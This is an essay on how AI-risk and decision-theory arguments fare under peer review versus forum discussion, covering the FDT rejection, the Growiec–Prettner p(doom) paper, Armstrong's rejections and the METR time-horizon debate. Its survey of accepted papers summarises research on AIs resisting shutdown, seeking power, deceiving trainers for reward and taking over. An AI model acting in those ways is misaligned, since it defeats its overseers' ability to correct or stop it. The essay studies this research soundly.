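Most of the replies appeared on LessWrong or under the critics' own posts. In *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a LessWrong discussion from January 2019, some commenters said the blackmail example was logically impossible because nobody would blackmail an FDT agent. That misreads Schwarz, whose blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss an imperfect blackmailer and still say the victim should refuse.

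The commenter dxu made a more interesting case. In dxu's example, a superintelligence predicts whether you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess and gives you $500 if you would, so your payment depends on a game that never takes place. Similarly, dxu argued, someone who seems to be facing blackmail may be a hypothetical person whose refusal is why the real one never receives the demand. Schwarz assumes that the circumstances leading up to a choice don't matter once you face it, and dxu thought academic philosophers were nearly incapable of seeing this as an assumption.

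A reader in the same discussion answered that if FDT depends on being unsure whether you exist, the paper should have said so and argued for it. The reader also thought it was premature to blame the philosophers' rigidity. Schwarz replied in 2020 that he thought the circumstances leading up to a choice were generally irrelevant, and that he knew FDT implied otherwise. He said he had found no convincing argument against his view in the paper or in dxu's comment.

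In 2022 a commenter on Schwarz's blog accused him of major mistakes. The commenter correctly objected, among other things, that FDT doesn't always tell the victim to refuse, because some blackmailers make their demands without predicting anything. Suppose refusing costs $100,000, and people who would pay always receive a demand for $1. Someone who would pay then loses $1. Someone who would refuse loses, on average, $100,000 multiplied by the chance of receiving a demand anyway, so FDT recommends refusing only if that chance is below 1 in 100,000. Schwarz replied that some blackmailers could in principle be that reliable, so his example still works. He added that the hubris of FDT's defenders was another reason for its poor reception among philosophers.

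The strongest replies came from people at MIRI. Researcher Abram Demski compared MacAskill's complaint about the bomb to that of a gambler who takes an excellent bet and loses. Agents who would take the left box save $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and MacAskill's example is the exception. A MIRI employee who had edited "Cheating Death in Damascus" compared the objection to calling the victims of a plane crash foolish for boarding. Other commenters noted that if a driver rescued you from a desert only because she could tell that you would pay her, MacAskill's principle would also forbid you to pay. These replies show that the advice is less absurd than it looks, but they don't refute someone who insists that a choice should depend on what you now know.

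Demski also conceded that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not giving a simple setting with a rigorous definition of a fair problem. He measured a policy's success by how well it does according to the probabilities you had before seeing anything. MacAskill, who had learned of this measure from Demski's comment on a draft, found it striking that it wasn't in the paper. Demski called the lack of an account of counterpossibles a grave difficulty, though he thought rival theories would eventually face it too. The MIRI editor wished the case for considering more than an act's own effects had been more compelling.

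These concessions are good evidence that Schwarz was a competent referee who had not simply missed the point, because people who understood the theory and believed in it still recognised some of the faults he had found.

### Submission, competence and luck

This case counts against the evasion account, at least in its strict form. Yudkowsky and Soares sent a central piece of their work to a journal, revised it and sent it back. People who expect a paper to fail under expert scrutiny don't usually submit it twice. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky regards decision theory as his main area of research, so the paper's failure would have mattered to him. But they may have been overconfident about this argument, and their conduct here doesn't show what they did with their other arguments.

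The two cases also count against the claim that no venue could judge the work. The journal found a referee who followed the argument closely enough to recommend a specific reformulation, and who thought a theory he considered wrong could deserve publication. The *Journal of Philosophy* then published a defence of the same theory. So a defender of agent foundations can't reasonably say that philosophy journals reject this material because it is strange or because it comes from MIRI.

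The effort required to publish explains the record better. Schwarz thought the paper needed a few more rounds of major revision. The year he published his account, MIRI announced that it wanted its researchers to spend less time on exposition. The authors could have decided that further rounds weren't worth the effort without fearing referees or believing them incompetent.

It's harder to say why one paper succeeded and the other failed, because they differ in too many ways. The main reason is probably that Levinstein knew the literature and how to write for its readers. His academic position could also have helped. The manuscript left out the authors' names and their citations of MIRI's earlier work, but any referee who searched for "functional decision theory" could have found out who wrote it. With acceptance rates that low, luck must also have played a part. The rejected paper might have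 passed with another referee, and the accepted one might have failed if Schwarz had refereed it.

The public record is also incomplete. Schwarz lightly edited his objections and left several out. The editors' letter isn't public, and neither are the *Journal of Philosophy*'s reports. Its referees may have pressed the authors on counterpossibles and accepted their answer, or they may never have raised the subject. Outsiders know this much about the rejection only because the referee chose to write about it, so the case may well be atypical.

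Decision theory is also an unusually favourable test case within agent foundations, because philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem in journals since 1969 and an editor can easily find referees for a paper about it. There is no comparable group of referees for an essay on whether training gives AI systems hidden goals. Neither paper's abstract mentions AI. The *Journal of Philosophy*'s referees thought a defence of FDT was worth publishing, but that is no evidence that they would accept a claim that FDT matters for making advanced AI safe.

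## What happened to other submissions

Levinstein and Soares could defend functional decision theory in a philosophy journal without mentioning AI. That wasn't an option for Jakub Growiec, of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, and Klaus Prettner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, whose paper tried to work out how much people should pay to reduce the risk of AI killing everyone. In November 2025 Growiec reported that the paper had been desk-rejected seven times. On the eighth attempt, the journal sent it to referees but then rejected it.

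One of the desk rejections came from *Futures*, a journal devoted to foresight, whose editors called the results potentially interesting but the topic out of scope. This is surprising, since the topic was human extinction. The editors may have meant that a mathematical model of economic growth belonged in an economics journal, but their one-line refusal didn't explain the decision.

### The argument about growth and extinction

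In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless. The paper assumes an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people can. Such an AI would probably also end up making the important decisions, partly because a firm that waited for slow human managers would lose to one that didn't.

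After a takeover, disaster can come about in two ways. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start, with probability *p₃*. Or its goals may be good at first, but it may fail to correct them when circumstances change, with probability *p₄*. So, once AI has taken over:

*p(doom) = p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄*

To get the overall figure, they multiply this by the chance that such an AI arrives and the chance that it takes over.

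Whether the gamble is worth taking depends heavily on how fast extra wealth loses its value, which Growiec and Prettner represent with a number θ. If θ is 2, the value of consuming *C* times the bare minimum for survival is 1 − 1/*C*, and the value of being dead is 0. In a simplified, one-off version of the choice with invented numbers, people who already consume ten times the minimum have a value of 0.9. Unlimited wealth could raise that only to 1, so they should refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of extinction. If θ is 1, value is the logarithm of *C* and has no upper limit. The same people, offered a hundredfold increase in consumption, should then accept a risk of up to 67%, and more if the increase is larger.

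Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which they say most estimates of individual risk aversion support. With those values, they find that a planner acting for everyone would pay a lot to reduce the risk and would often choose not to build the AI.

### Which objections were competent

Growiec published what he called the referees' key arguments, with his replies. One referee complained that the probabilities were "highly subjective" and lacked empirical support. The other, whose whole report was four short sentences, also wanted more factual support. Growiec answered that nobody can measure how often humanity has lost control of a superhuman AI and died out. He added that the central argument doesn't depend on specific probabilities, because even a very small chance of extinction justifies spending more on safety.

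His answer covers only some of the paper's conclusions. The case for spending something on safety holds for almost any probability, but the claim that people might do better not to build the AI depends on what the probability is. In the simplified example with θ at 2, if *p₃* and *p₄* are both 3%, the risk of doom is about 6% and people should go ahead. If both are 10%, the risk is 19% and they shouldn't. The March 2025 abstract included both claims and also called current safety efforts "vastly insufficient", a judgment that depends on the size of the risk and on how much each dollar reduces it.

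The introduction to that version also promised to assess the probabilities, but the section meant to do this ended with the formula and a remark that one ought to assess them. So the referees had found a real gap, although asking for data was the wrong remedy. It would have been more useful to ask which conclusions held for any probability and which depended on a particular one.

The referee's second complaint was that the definitions of alignment and "correctability" were too abstract and offered no practical route to implementation. The paper's term was "corrigibility", and the mistake suggests that the referee didn't know the alignment literature. Asking for a practical route was also unreasonable, because economists can estimate the value of a cure for a disease without knowing how to make one.

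A specialist could have raised a better objection to the same definition. In alignment research, a corrigible system is usually one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Growiec and Prettner cite the 2015 paper that introduced this usage, but they apply the word to an AI that corrects its own goals as it learns. The difference matters in their model because nobody can correct the AI after the takeover. An AI that resists being switched off but looks after people perfectly is corrigible in their sense but not in the usual one.

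The referee's last objection was that the paper was too absolute in treating a takeover as irreversible. Growiec replied with a joke about action heroes beating the machines. The objection was probably the referee's best, since the paper justified the assumption in one sentence, which said that AI capabilities grow much faster than human ones. The paper's own list of possible failures included an AI that stops working and leaves people to rebuild, perhaps successfully. Adding a chance of recovery to the formula would have been easy, and would have lowered the estimated risk without removing the case for spending on safety.

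None of the objections Growiec listed was about a mistake in the mathematics, and a more generous editor might have asked for a revision. But Growiec chose which objections to list, and the full referee reports aren't public.

### The paper gets published

The paper has since come out in a refereed journal. Growiec's university page and RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, both list it as article 107718 in volume 163 of *Economic Modelling* (2026). Other articles in the volume deal with unemployment in Indonesia and competition in free-to-air broadcasting, so the journal wasn't set up by people worried about AI.

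Growiec and Prettner had revised the paper in April 2026, and in that version they thank two reviewers and an editor. In a new section on calibrating p(doom), they say they make no prediction about what will happen and present their work as an answer to questions about what people ought to do. They kept the assumption that a takeover is irreversible, so the second set of referees evidently didn't insist on dropping it.

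Growiec and Prettner also toned the paper down. In the revised abstract, they describe abundance before extinction instead of after it, call current safety efforts "insufficient" instead of "vastly insufficient", and cut the sentence about preferring not to develop the technology. In the body of the paper, they replaced a self-replicating nanobot with bacteria used for energy production as an example of something an AI might make that would kill people. The model behind these examples is much the same. It isn't clear which changes the journal asked for and which the authors made to improve their chances.

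Growiec had offered two explanations for the earlier rejections. He thought journals prefer empirical studies, even though AI changes so fast that the data are out of date by the time anyone analyses them. He also suspected that the idea of extinction scares editors.

Growiec's own publication record makes the suspicion about fear less convincing. His *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (2024) had already discussed the danger in a journal published by a technical university in Vilnius, which received the article in July 2023 and accepted it in March 2024. That same year, Charles Jones of Stanford published "The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a far more prestigious journal. Growiec attributes this to Jones's reputation, which may well have helped.

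Jones's article could also have made Growiec and Prettner's later paper harder to publish. Jones had already shown how much the answer depends on whether the value of wealth has a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner add a fuller set of scenarios and the possibility that an AI that starts out safe becomes dangerous later. An editor might have thought that too small an advance even if the subject didn't worry them.

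In a later comment, Growiec gave a more ordinary explanation. He wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors like to play safe, so a small modification of an established model is much easier to publish. This would apply to unconventional economics on any subject. A researcher who replied to his original complaint had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI, after many rejections, and had found it even harder to publish on surviving a nuclear winter. This suggests the difficulty extends to other work on unprecedented catastrophes, though it is one person's impression.

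### Seven philosophy journals

One paper on anthropic decision theory was never published in a journal. In the comments on the LessWrong post *The doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, its author described what happened to it. He is almost certainly Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The commenter calls the paper his own, another participant calls him Stuart, and Armstrong submitted the paper to arXiv in October 2011.

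Anthropic reasoning is about how people should treat their own existence as evidence, and is unrelated to the AI company of that name. Philosophers often discuss it through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first time. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is a half, and others say a third.

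Armstrong (2011) sets the probability aside and asks what Beauty should do. Suppose that each time she wakes she can pay *x* dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, the ticket's expected value is:

*½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 1.5x*

She should therefore buy whenever *x* is below two-thirds of a dollar. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, the two tickets she buys after tails count as one:

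*½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x*

Now she should buy only below 50 cents. The apparent disagreement about probability has become a difference in what she values. Armstrong applied the same method to the Doomsday argument, which concludes from our apparently early place in human history that extinction is probably near.

He sent the paper to *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some rejected it outright. Others asked him to revise and resubmit, then rejected the revised version, a few times narrowly. He recalled that reviewers thought it wasn't important enough, or were committed to assigning probabilities and didn't like his approach. Some said he had explained it badly, but they disagreed about which explanations were bad.

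Armstrong thought his paper failed because a philosopher who has spent years on the probability question in the Sleeping Beauty problem may be a poor judge of a proposal to drop that question, even if competent to judge the problem itself. He said the paper was irrelevant to specialists in anthropic probability because it answered a different question and called theirs meaningless. But he also acknowledged leaving out work in probability and decision theory that might have supported such a strong claim, and another participant suggested adding it as the obvious next step. A referee who thinks the probability question makes sense could reasonably have wanted that argument before recommending publication.

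The inconsistent comments are weak evidence of bad refereeing. Reviewers who are guessing will give different reasons, but so will careful reviewers of a paper with several faults. Nobody without the reports can tell which happened here.

Armstrong plainly wasn't avoiding criticism, since he faced one set of academic referees after another while discussing the ideas informally. But a reader who finds the paper on arXiv today sees a preprint from 2011 and no sign that it was submitted to seven journals. The rejections also hurt the field. He had hoped to use the paper to interest philosophers in updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory in which agents choose a policy as if they hadn't yet observed anything. He dropped the plan when he couldn't publish the paper.

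### Arguments that referees accepted

Several of the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI have passed peer review. One is that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Alexander Turner and co-authors, presented a mathematical version of this argument at NeurIPS in 2021.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can either switch itself off or carry on to a junction where it chooses between two other outcomes. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three outcomes. In four of them, the best outcome lies beyond the junction, so the agent does best by staying on. With a hundred outcomes beyond the junction, it would stay on in 100 cases out of 101. Turner and co-authors proved much more general results of this kind.

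Their theorems are about the share of possible rewards for which an optimal agent would seek power. But developers don't choose rewards at random, and training doesn't usually produce an optimal agent. So a referee could accept the proofs and still doubt that real systems will seek power.

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann published "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" at ICLR in 2024. They argue that training could lead an advanced AI to act deceptively to get reward and to develop goals its developers didn't intend, which it would then pursue by gaining power. Their argument is very close to the standard one about hidden goals, and it passed peer review.

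Elliott Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem" appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop people pressing a shutdown button, or try to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. The same journal has published "Shutdown-Seeking AI" by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, who consider giving an AI the final goal of being shut down. Its referees have also accepted a paper on the other side of the debate, David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which argues against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability.

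In 2025 the position paper track at ICML accepted "Gradual Disempowerment" by Jan Kulveit and co-authors. They argue that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments little by little, as AI makes human participation less necessary, without any AI seizing power. Co-author David Krueger had complained in 2023 that safety researchers didn't publish.

Journals have continued to publish such work in 2026. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk. *AI and Ethics* received it on 20 August 2025 and accepted it 97 days later. *Ethics and Information Technology* published *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026), which reconstructs three common objections, including that worrying about extinction distracts from other harms and that people will have chances to intervene before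 it is too late. According to its abstract, scepticism about existential risk has had plenty of media coverage but little rigorous treatment in academic journals. If so, a layperson who discounts unrefereed warnings about AI should be equally careful about unrefereed reassurance.

These acceptances show that referees don't routinely reject AI risk arguments. The acceptances are weaker evidence that the conclusions are right, because other referees may be as willing as Schwarz, the referee in the functional decision theory case, to approve arguments that don't convince them.

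### What the authors changed

The Growiec and Prettner paper is the best evidence of how authors adapt, because both versions are public. Growiec and Prettner weakened several claims and said more clearly which questions they were answering. These changes made the paper easier to defend without requiring them to give up the main argument.

Ngo's argument also changed before it reached ICLR. He first posted it under his own name in 2022, on the forums and arXiv. Chan and Mindermann then joined him for a major rewrite, which tied the claims more closely to research on existing neural networks. Reviewers at a machine-learning conference could compare that version with findings they already knew, which would have been harder with an argument about an unspecified superintelligence.

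Turner and Thornley both gave referees theorems to check. These theorems establish less than many forum posts claim, but their conclusions are exact, and critics can object to particular assumptions. Thornley also presented his as a puzzle for decision theorists, who would recognise the conditions and might want to dispute one of them. Kulveit and co-authors offered no theorem of that kind and submitted their paper to a track that explicitly invites arguments.

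A commenter on Armstrong's rejections knew many people who regularly published in journals, and said that doing so took a lot of "academic market research", meaning finding out what a particular set of readers wants. The commenter thought this made the work stronger in the end, but suspected that it was much harder for ideas far from the academic mainstream. Armstrong's proposal may have been one of those ideas. He could have added the missing literature, but he couldn't have presented his proposal as a contribution to anthropic probability without giving up its main point.

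Revising a paper to satisfy referees can mislead readers. If a paper passes because its authors replaced "AI will probably seek power" with a theorem about optimal agents, the stronger claim is still unrefereed, but people may still cite the paper in support of it. A layperson who hears that an argument has passed peer review should check whether the published version reaches the same conclusion as the one in circulation.

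### Who gets into the record

Even good papers get multiple rejections. Schwarz put the acceptance rate at highly ranked philosophy journals at 5% at most. At a 5% rate, the chance that seven journals all reject a paper is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, if their decisions are independent. If the journals are hostile and the chance of acceptance at each is only 1%, the chance that all seven reject it is about 93%. Armstrong's seven rejections are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the journals were hostile as if they treated him like anyone else.

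That calculation is rough, because some of the seven journals are less selective than others, and verdicts on the same paper aren't independent when it has the same faults at each journal. The invitations to revise also suggest that several editors took Armstrong seriously, which would be less likely if they despised the subject.

Growiec's seven desk rejections are harder to interpret because he named only one of the journals and desk rejection rates vary widely. His case does show how the timing of a complaint can mislead. He wrote his in November, after eight failed submissions, and a reader who saw only that account would think no journal would take the paper, but it was in print within a year. Authors have much more reason to describe their rejections while they are still angry than to come back and report a later acceptance.

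The list of accepted papers has the opposite bias. Turner's paper is in the NeurIPS proceedings, but there is no list of papers on power-seeking that NeurIPS rejected. The researcher with about ten acceptances mentioned "many rejections" without giving a number, so their acceptance rate is also unknown.

People who never submit are missing from these cases, and they matter most to the evasion account. Armstrong, Growiec and Prettner didn't avoid referees, and outsiders heard of their rejections because they submitted their work. Their persistence is very weak evidence about people who wrote forum posts and never tried to submit them.

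Some of those authors may have tried once and given up. Another participant in the discussion with Armstrong had found a fairly simple improvement to a widely used cryptography tool while interning at an industrial laboratory. The intern spent a month or two writing it up for a leading conference, with help from a former professor. The reviewers sent back short comments and seemed to have missed the main idea. The former professor was unsurprised and wanted to discuss where to send it next, but the intern gave up on academic publishing and preferred to post ideas on a mailing list, where people who understood them replied at once. Anyone looking at the intern's later work would have seen only unrefereed posts.

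Researchers could gather better evidence. Because ICLR makes its rejections public, they could collect every alignment paper submitted in a given year, accepted or not, and compare the reviews with those of other papers that received similar scores. That would show how reviewers treat the authors who submit. To learn about other authors, researchers would have to take a random sample of substantial forum posts and ask each author whether they ever sent the argument to a journal or conference, and what response they received.

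## How well referees and forum commenters catch errors

Both explanations for why AI risk work goes unrefereed depend on assumptions about how well referees catch errors. Authors have reason to fear a journal only if its referees would probably find the flaws in their arguments. People who blame the venues often add that forum readers check arguments as well as referees do. Researchers have studied referees for decades, though seldom with conceptual arguments. There is very little evidence about forum readers.

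### Two committees judging the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, had two separate committees review a tenth of that year's submissions. Both committees accepted 22 of the 166 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The committees did a good deal better than a lottery. Two committees drawing lots at the same acceptance rates would have disagreed about roughly 64 papers and agreed to accept only 11, half as many as the real committees did.

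NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. The committees disagreed about 23% of 882 papers, and the organisers again estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they reran the process. So reviewing hadn't become noticeably more arbitrary as the conference grew. The organisers also concluded that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary.

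These experiments measure consistency, which is only indirectly related to catching errors. Two committees can miss the same mistake, or agree that a theorem is correct but disagree about whether it's interesting enough to publish. Cortes and Lawrence reanalysed the 2014 scores and attributed about half of the variation to reviewers' subjective judgement. The subjective share could easily be larger in agent foundations, where experts often accept a proof but argue about its importance.

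### Why citations are a poor test of soundness

David Thorstad's case for refereeing relies partly on two large studies that compare reviewers' opinions with later citations. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) looked at more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health had funded since 1980. Projects whose scores were one standard deviation worse produced 7% fewer publications and received 15% fewer citations. The link remained after Li and Agha allowed for the applicants' track records and institutions. But Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data a year later and found that scores were a poor guide to productivity among the best-scoring fifth of proposals, the group within which funders often have to choose.

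David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) did something similar with nearly 30,000 submissions to four economics journals. Papers with more favourable referee reports tended to get more citations. But among papers with equally good reports, those by people who had already published a lot got many more citations than the rest. Perhaps the referees held well-known authors to a higher standard. Or perhaps economists cite well-known authors more regardless of quality, in which case citations partly measure fame.

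A citation shows that another researcher found some use for a paper, which may be to say that it's wrong. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared studies that other teams had tried to replicate, taken from psychology, economics and general science journals. The studies that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. After a failure became public, only 12% of new citations mentioned it.

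Citations are probably an even worse guide to the soundness of a conceptual argument about AI, because nobody can rerun the argument and report that it failed. If a small community accepts a premise and builds on it, its members will cite the original paper whether or not the premise is true. The results from Li and Agha and from Card and DellaVigna are good evidence that reviewers can recognise work their colleagues will value, but much weaker evidence that reviewers can tell when an argument is unsound.

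### Errors that get past referees

A more direct test is to plant errors in a paper and count how many the referees find. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) did this with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The first paper they sent out contained nine major errors, and the average reviewer found 2.6. A short training course made little difference.

Most papers have more than one referee. If each of three referees has a 29% chance of noticing a particular error, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is:

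*1 − 0.71³ ≈ 64%*

The true figure is probably lower, because referees tend to notice the same obvious errors and overlook the same subtle ones.

Machine-learning conferences let errors through too. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi, James Zou and colleagues used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated figure in a table. The model flagged an average of 3.8 per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Human experts checked 316 of the suspected mistakes, from several venues, and confirmed 263. Most were fairly minor, so they don't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong.

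Elton, in *A Defense of Peer Review*, wants scientists to strengthen the system but admits that plenty of junk science appears in top journals. Still, 89% of researchers in a survey by Mark Ware said peer review had improved their last published paper. A physicist on LessWrong said that in their experience with a few refereed papers, the only useful comment had been about a typo in an equation.

This evidence makes the strict form of the evasion account a little less plausible. An author who knew about a subtle flaw would often not need to avoid referees, because the flaw would have a reasonable chance of getting past two or three of them. Authors may still avoid review if they overestimate referees or fear rejection more than exposure. The evidence also means that a paper's acceptance gives readers less assurance than many of them suppose.

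### A forum in place of a journal

The Alignment Forum launched in October 2018, replacing the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. At the launch, its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference. But they thought an online forum could provide faster and more comprehensive peer review, and so help the field develop good standards. They also wanted to coordinate researchers with very different approaches and bring in new researchers.

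So the founders offered the forum as a better form of review, not as a way to avoid review. They were clearly right that it is faster, since a reader can reply within minutes, but it's less obvious that the reviews are more comprehensive.

In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, the philosophers Arvan, Bright and Heesen compare journal refereeing with the open discussion of preprints in parts of mathematics and physics. They expect open discussion to be better at sorting papers by quality, because more people will assess each paper and larger groups tend to judge better. Bright and Heesen separately argue for publishing first and reviewing afterwards, so that experts can build on a paper while others are still vetting it.

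The claim about larger groups comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each reader has a 60% chance of judging a paper correctly, the readers judge independently, and the majority decides. The majority will be right about 65% of the time with three readers and about 85% with 25.

If each reader is right only 40% of the time, the effect reverses, and the majority is right 35% of the time with three readers and 15% with 25. This could happen on a forum where most readers have already accepted a false premise. Adding more readers like them would make the majority more confident and also more likely to be wrong.

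A forum can also catch a mistake without a majority vote, if one commenter points it out and everybody else then recognises it. If each reader has only a 10% chance of noticing the mistake, at least one of 25 independent readers will do so 93% of the time, compared with 27% for three. This works well for a slip in a calculation, which others can recognise once they're shown it, but badly for a disputed premise, where a lone critic may get outvoted.

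The calculation also depends on 25 people reading the post carefully. Arvan and colleagues assume that a crowd will, on average, supply more reviewers per article than a journal does. But attention on the Alignment Forum is very uneven. Jess Riedel and the other founders of the new alignment journal complained that only the most popular posts could count on in-depth expert review.

### Attempts to review forum posts properly

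In early 2021, Adam Shimi, who also proposed an alignment journal that year, started a project with two colleagues to review Alignment Forum posts in depth. They planned to ask authors and readers which reviews were useful, and hoped to produce guidelines for an official review process.

About two years later the forum still had no such process. One of the people running it wrote that many researchers had told him they wanted more review. He had hesitated to set up anything official, partly because the field was too young to agree on standards of quality. As a trial, he asked alignment researchers to join LessWrong's annual review, in which users vote on posts from an earlier year and write assessments of them. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021.

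An experienced alignment researcher replied that he had often complained about alignment posts being confused or stating claims without arguing for them, but he doubted that reviewers would do better than the authors. He expected them to repeat familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing. He also said that commenters on the two sites weren't very good at engaging with details, and that typical commenters didn't know enough machine learning to judge those in a technical paper.

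Another participant suggested dividing each review into two parts, one on the importance of the work and one on its methods. This participant thought forum discussion had plenty about importance but little about methods. The sceptical researcher thought academic referees had the opposite emphasis, usually checking only briefly that a paper is new and deals with a recognised problem, then spending most of the report on details.

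A third participant objected that reviewers can catch errors without being better than the authors, as long as they make different mistakes. The researcher conceded the point but still didn't think reviewers would catch much. That worry is serious in a close community, because its members are more likely to make the same mistakes.

The researcher had written several technical reviews on the forum in the previous six months, so some detailed criticism was public. He gave more of it privately. He said that making a private review public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to explain it to people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. An outsider therefore has good reason not to judge a post only by its comments, since the best criticism may have reached the author privately before the post appeared.

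Nobody seems to have run a version of Schroter's experiment on a forum, planting errors in posts and counting how many the commenters find. So the founders' optimism and the researcher's pessimism both depend on personal impressions.

### One paper with both kinds of comment

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the researcher who replied to Thorstad about a preprint having 97 citations and its refereed version 7. The researcher said that neither the referees' comments nor those on LessWrong were better in every respect. But the criticism that had proved strongest, that growth was faster than exponential, had appeared only on LessWrong and Twitter.

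This description fits *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and the researcher is presumably one of its 25 authors. Most of them worked at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mainly in software, and estimated how long a task could be before an AI model failed half the time. They called this length the model's time horizon, and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

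In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same amount of time. The first commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought that each would take less time than the one before, perhaps 10% less. Starting from seven months, all the later doublings would then fit into a limited period:

*7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months*

After 70 months the time horizon would be infinite, meaning that the AI could do tasks of any length. If each doubling took 20% less time, this would happen after 35 months.

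One of the paper's authors replied that he basically agreed. They had left out such a forecast because it seemed too speculative for an academic paper and nobody could say whether the right figure was 10% or 20%. Another reader pointed out that the paper already contained the main argument, in a passage about AI with an infinite time horizon. So the authors already had the LessWrong commenter's idea, but the academic format had discouraged them from developing it, and the forum gave them somewhere to discuss it.

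The criticism is also not yet proven. METR (2026) says there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but little data on exactly how. According to the refereed abstract, progress may have sped up since 2024, but that could equally be a change from one exponential to a steeper one.

The rest of the discussion is better evidence of what forum readers can do. One commenter noticed that nearly half the tasks took people under 30 seconds, and that these came from a different collection from the longer ones. Models might seem to be improving at long tasks when they were only improving at one collection. Another commenter checked each collection separately and found that task length explained 27% of the variation in success among the very short tasks and 48% in the main collection of longer ones. An author agreed that the short tasks added little independent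 evidence, and explained that older models had failed nearly all the longer ones.

Another reader questioned what the measure means for very long tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but other excellent mathematicians had tried and failed. Calling it a seven-year task suggests a mathematician can reliably do it in that time. An AI that could do half of all such tasks might already be better than people. This reply persuaded the first commenter to put less weight on part of his argument.

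These comments engage with details, contrary to the complaint about forum readers, and one reader caught a wrong total in a table caption. But the thread also digressed into world hunger and immigration. METR's paper was about as favourable a case as a forum could have, because it was famous, METR had released its data and code, and many LessWrong users can program. A long essay on what advanced AI would want gives readers much less to check.

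The claim that no referee raised the question of growth also comes from someone defending forum review against Thorstad. Referees may have influenced the paper in other ways, including its title, where "Long Tasks" became the more accurate "Long Software Tasks" in the refereed version. LessWrong readers had also asked how far the results applied outside software, so either group could have prompted the change, or the authors could have made it on their own.

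The citation figures don't show whether referees or forum commenters are better at catching errors. Kwa posted the preprint in March 2025, months before NeurIPS published the paper, and many researchers probably kept citing the version they already knew. But the figures are evidence against Thorstad's claim that scholars ignore unrefereed work, at least in machine learning.

LessWrong users also wrote separate posts about how people were interpreting the result. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, posted within weeks of the preprint, objects that the trend line has few points and that extending it doesn't exactly predict human-level AI by 2030. *How to game the METR plot*, posted after the paper had passed review, argues that discussion of AI in 2025 relied too heavily on 14 test prompts. Referees normally stop work once a paper is accepted, but forum readers can return to it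 when people draw stronger conclusions than the evidence supports.

### Criticism after publication

Late criticism can arrive after most readers have already seen the work, as the dispute over *AI 2027* illustrates. *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, appeared online in April 2025 and reached a very large audience. A pseudonymous blogger later examined the model behind its dates and posted a long critique, with code, and the authors responded. One defender called the exchange peer review in action. Others objected that most of the people who would ever read *AI 2027* had read it before the critique existed.

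The blogger did what a very good referee would have done, and probably spent far longer on it. But no editor could make the authors deal with the objections before publication, and anyone who read only the original forecast would not have learned of its mistakes.

### When most commenters agree with the author

Which errors each process catches depends a lot on who is reading. A specialist referee can use knowledge of a particular literature to find a broken step in an argument, as Wolfgang Schwarz did when he explained why Joyce's theorem didn't carry over to functional decision theory. Referees can also insist that authors weaken unsupported claims. They are less reliable with errors that take hours of recalculation to find and with ideas from outside their field. Growiec and Prettner's first referees asked for data but, as far as Growiec's account shows, never mentioned the paper's unusual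 definition of corrigibility.

Forum readers are good at finding small mistakes and odd definitions, and at seeing what a result implies for AI. When a post attracts enough attention, some of them will reanalyse the data. They have more trouble spotting faulty premises that most of them share.

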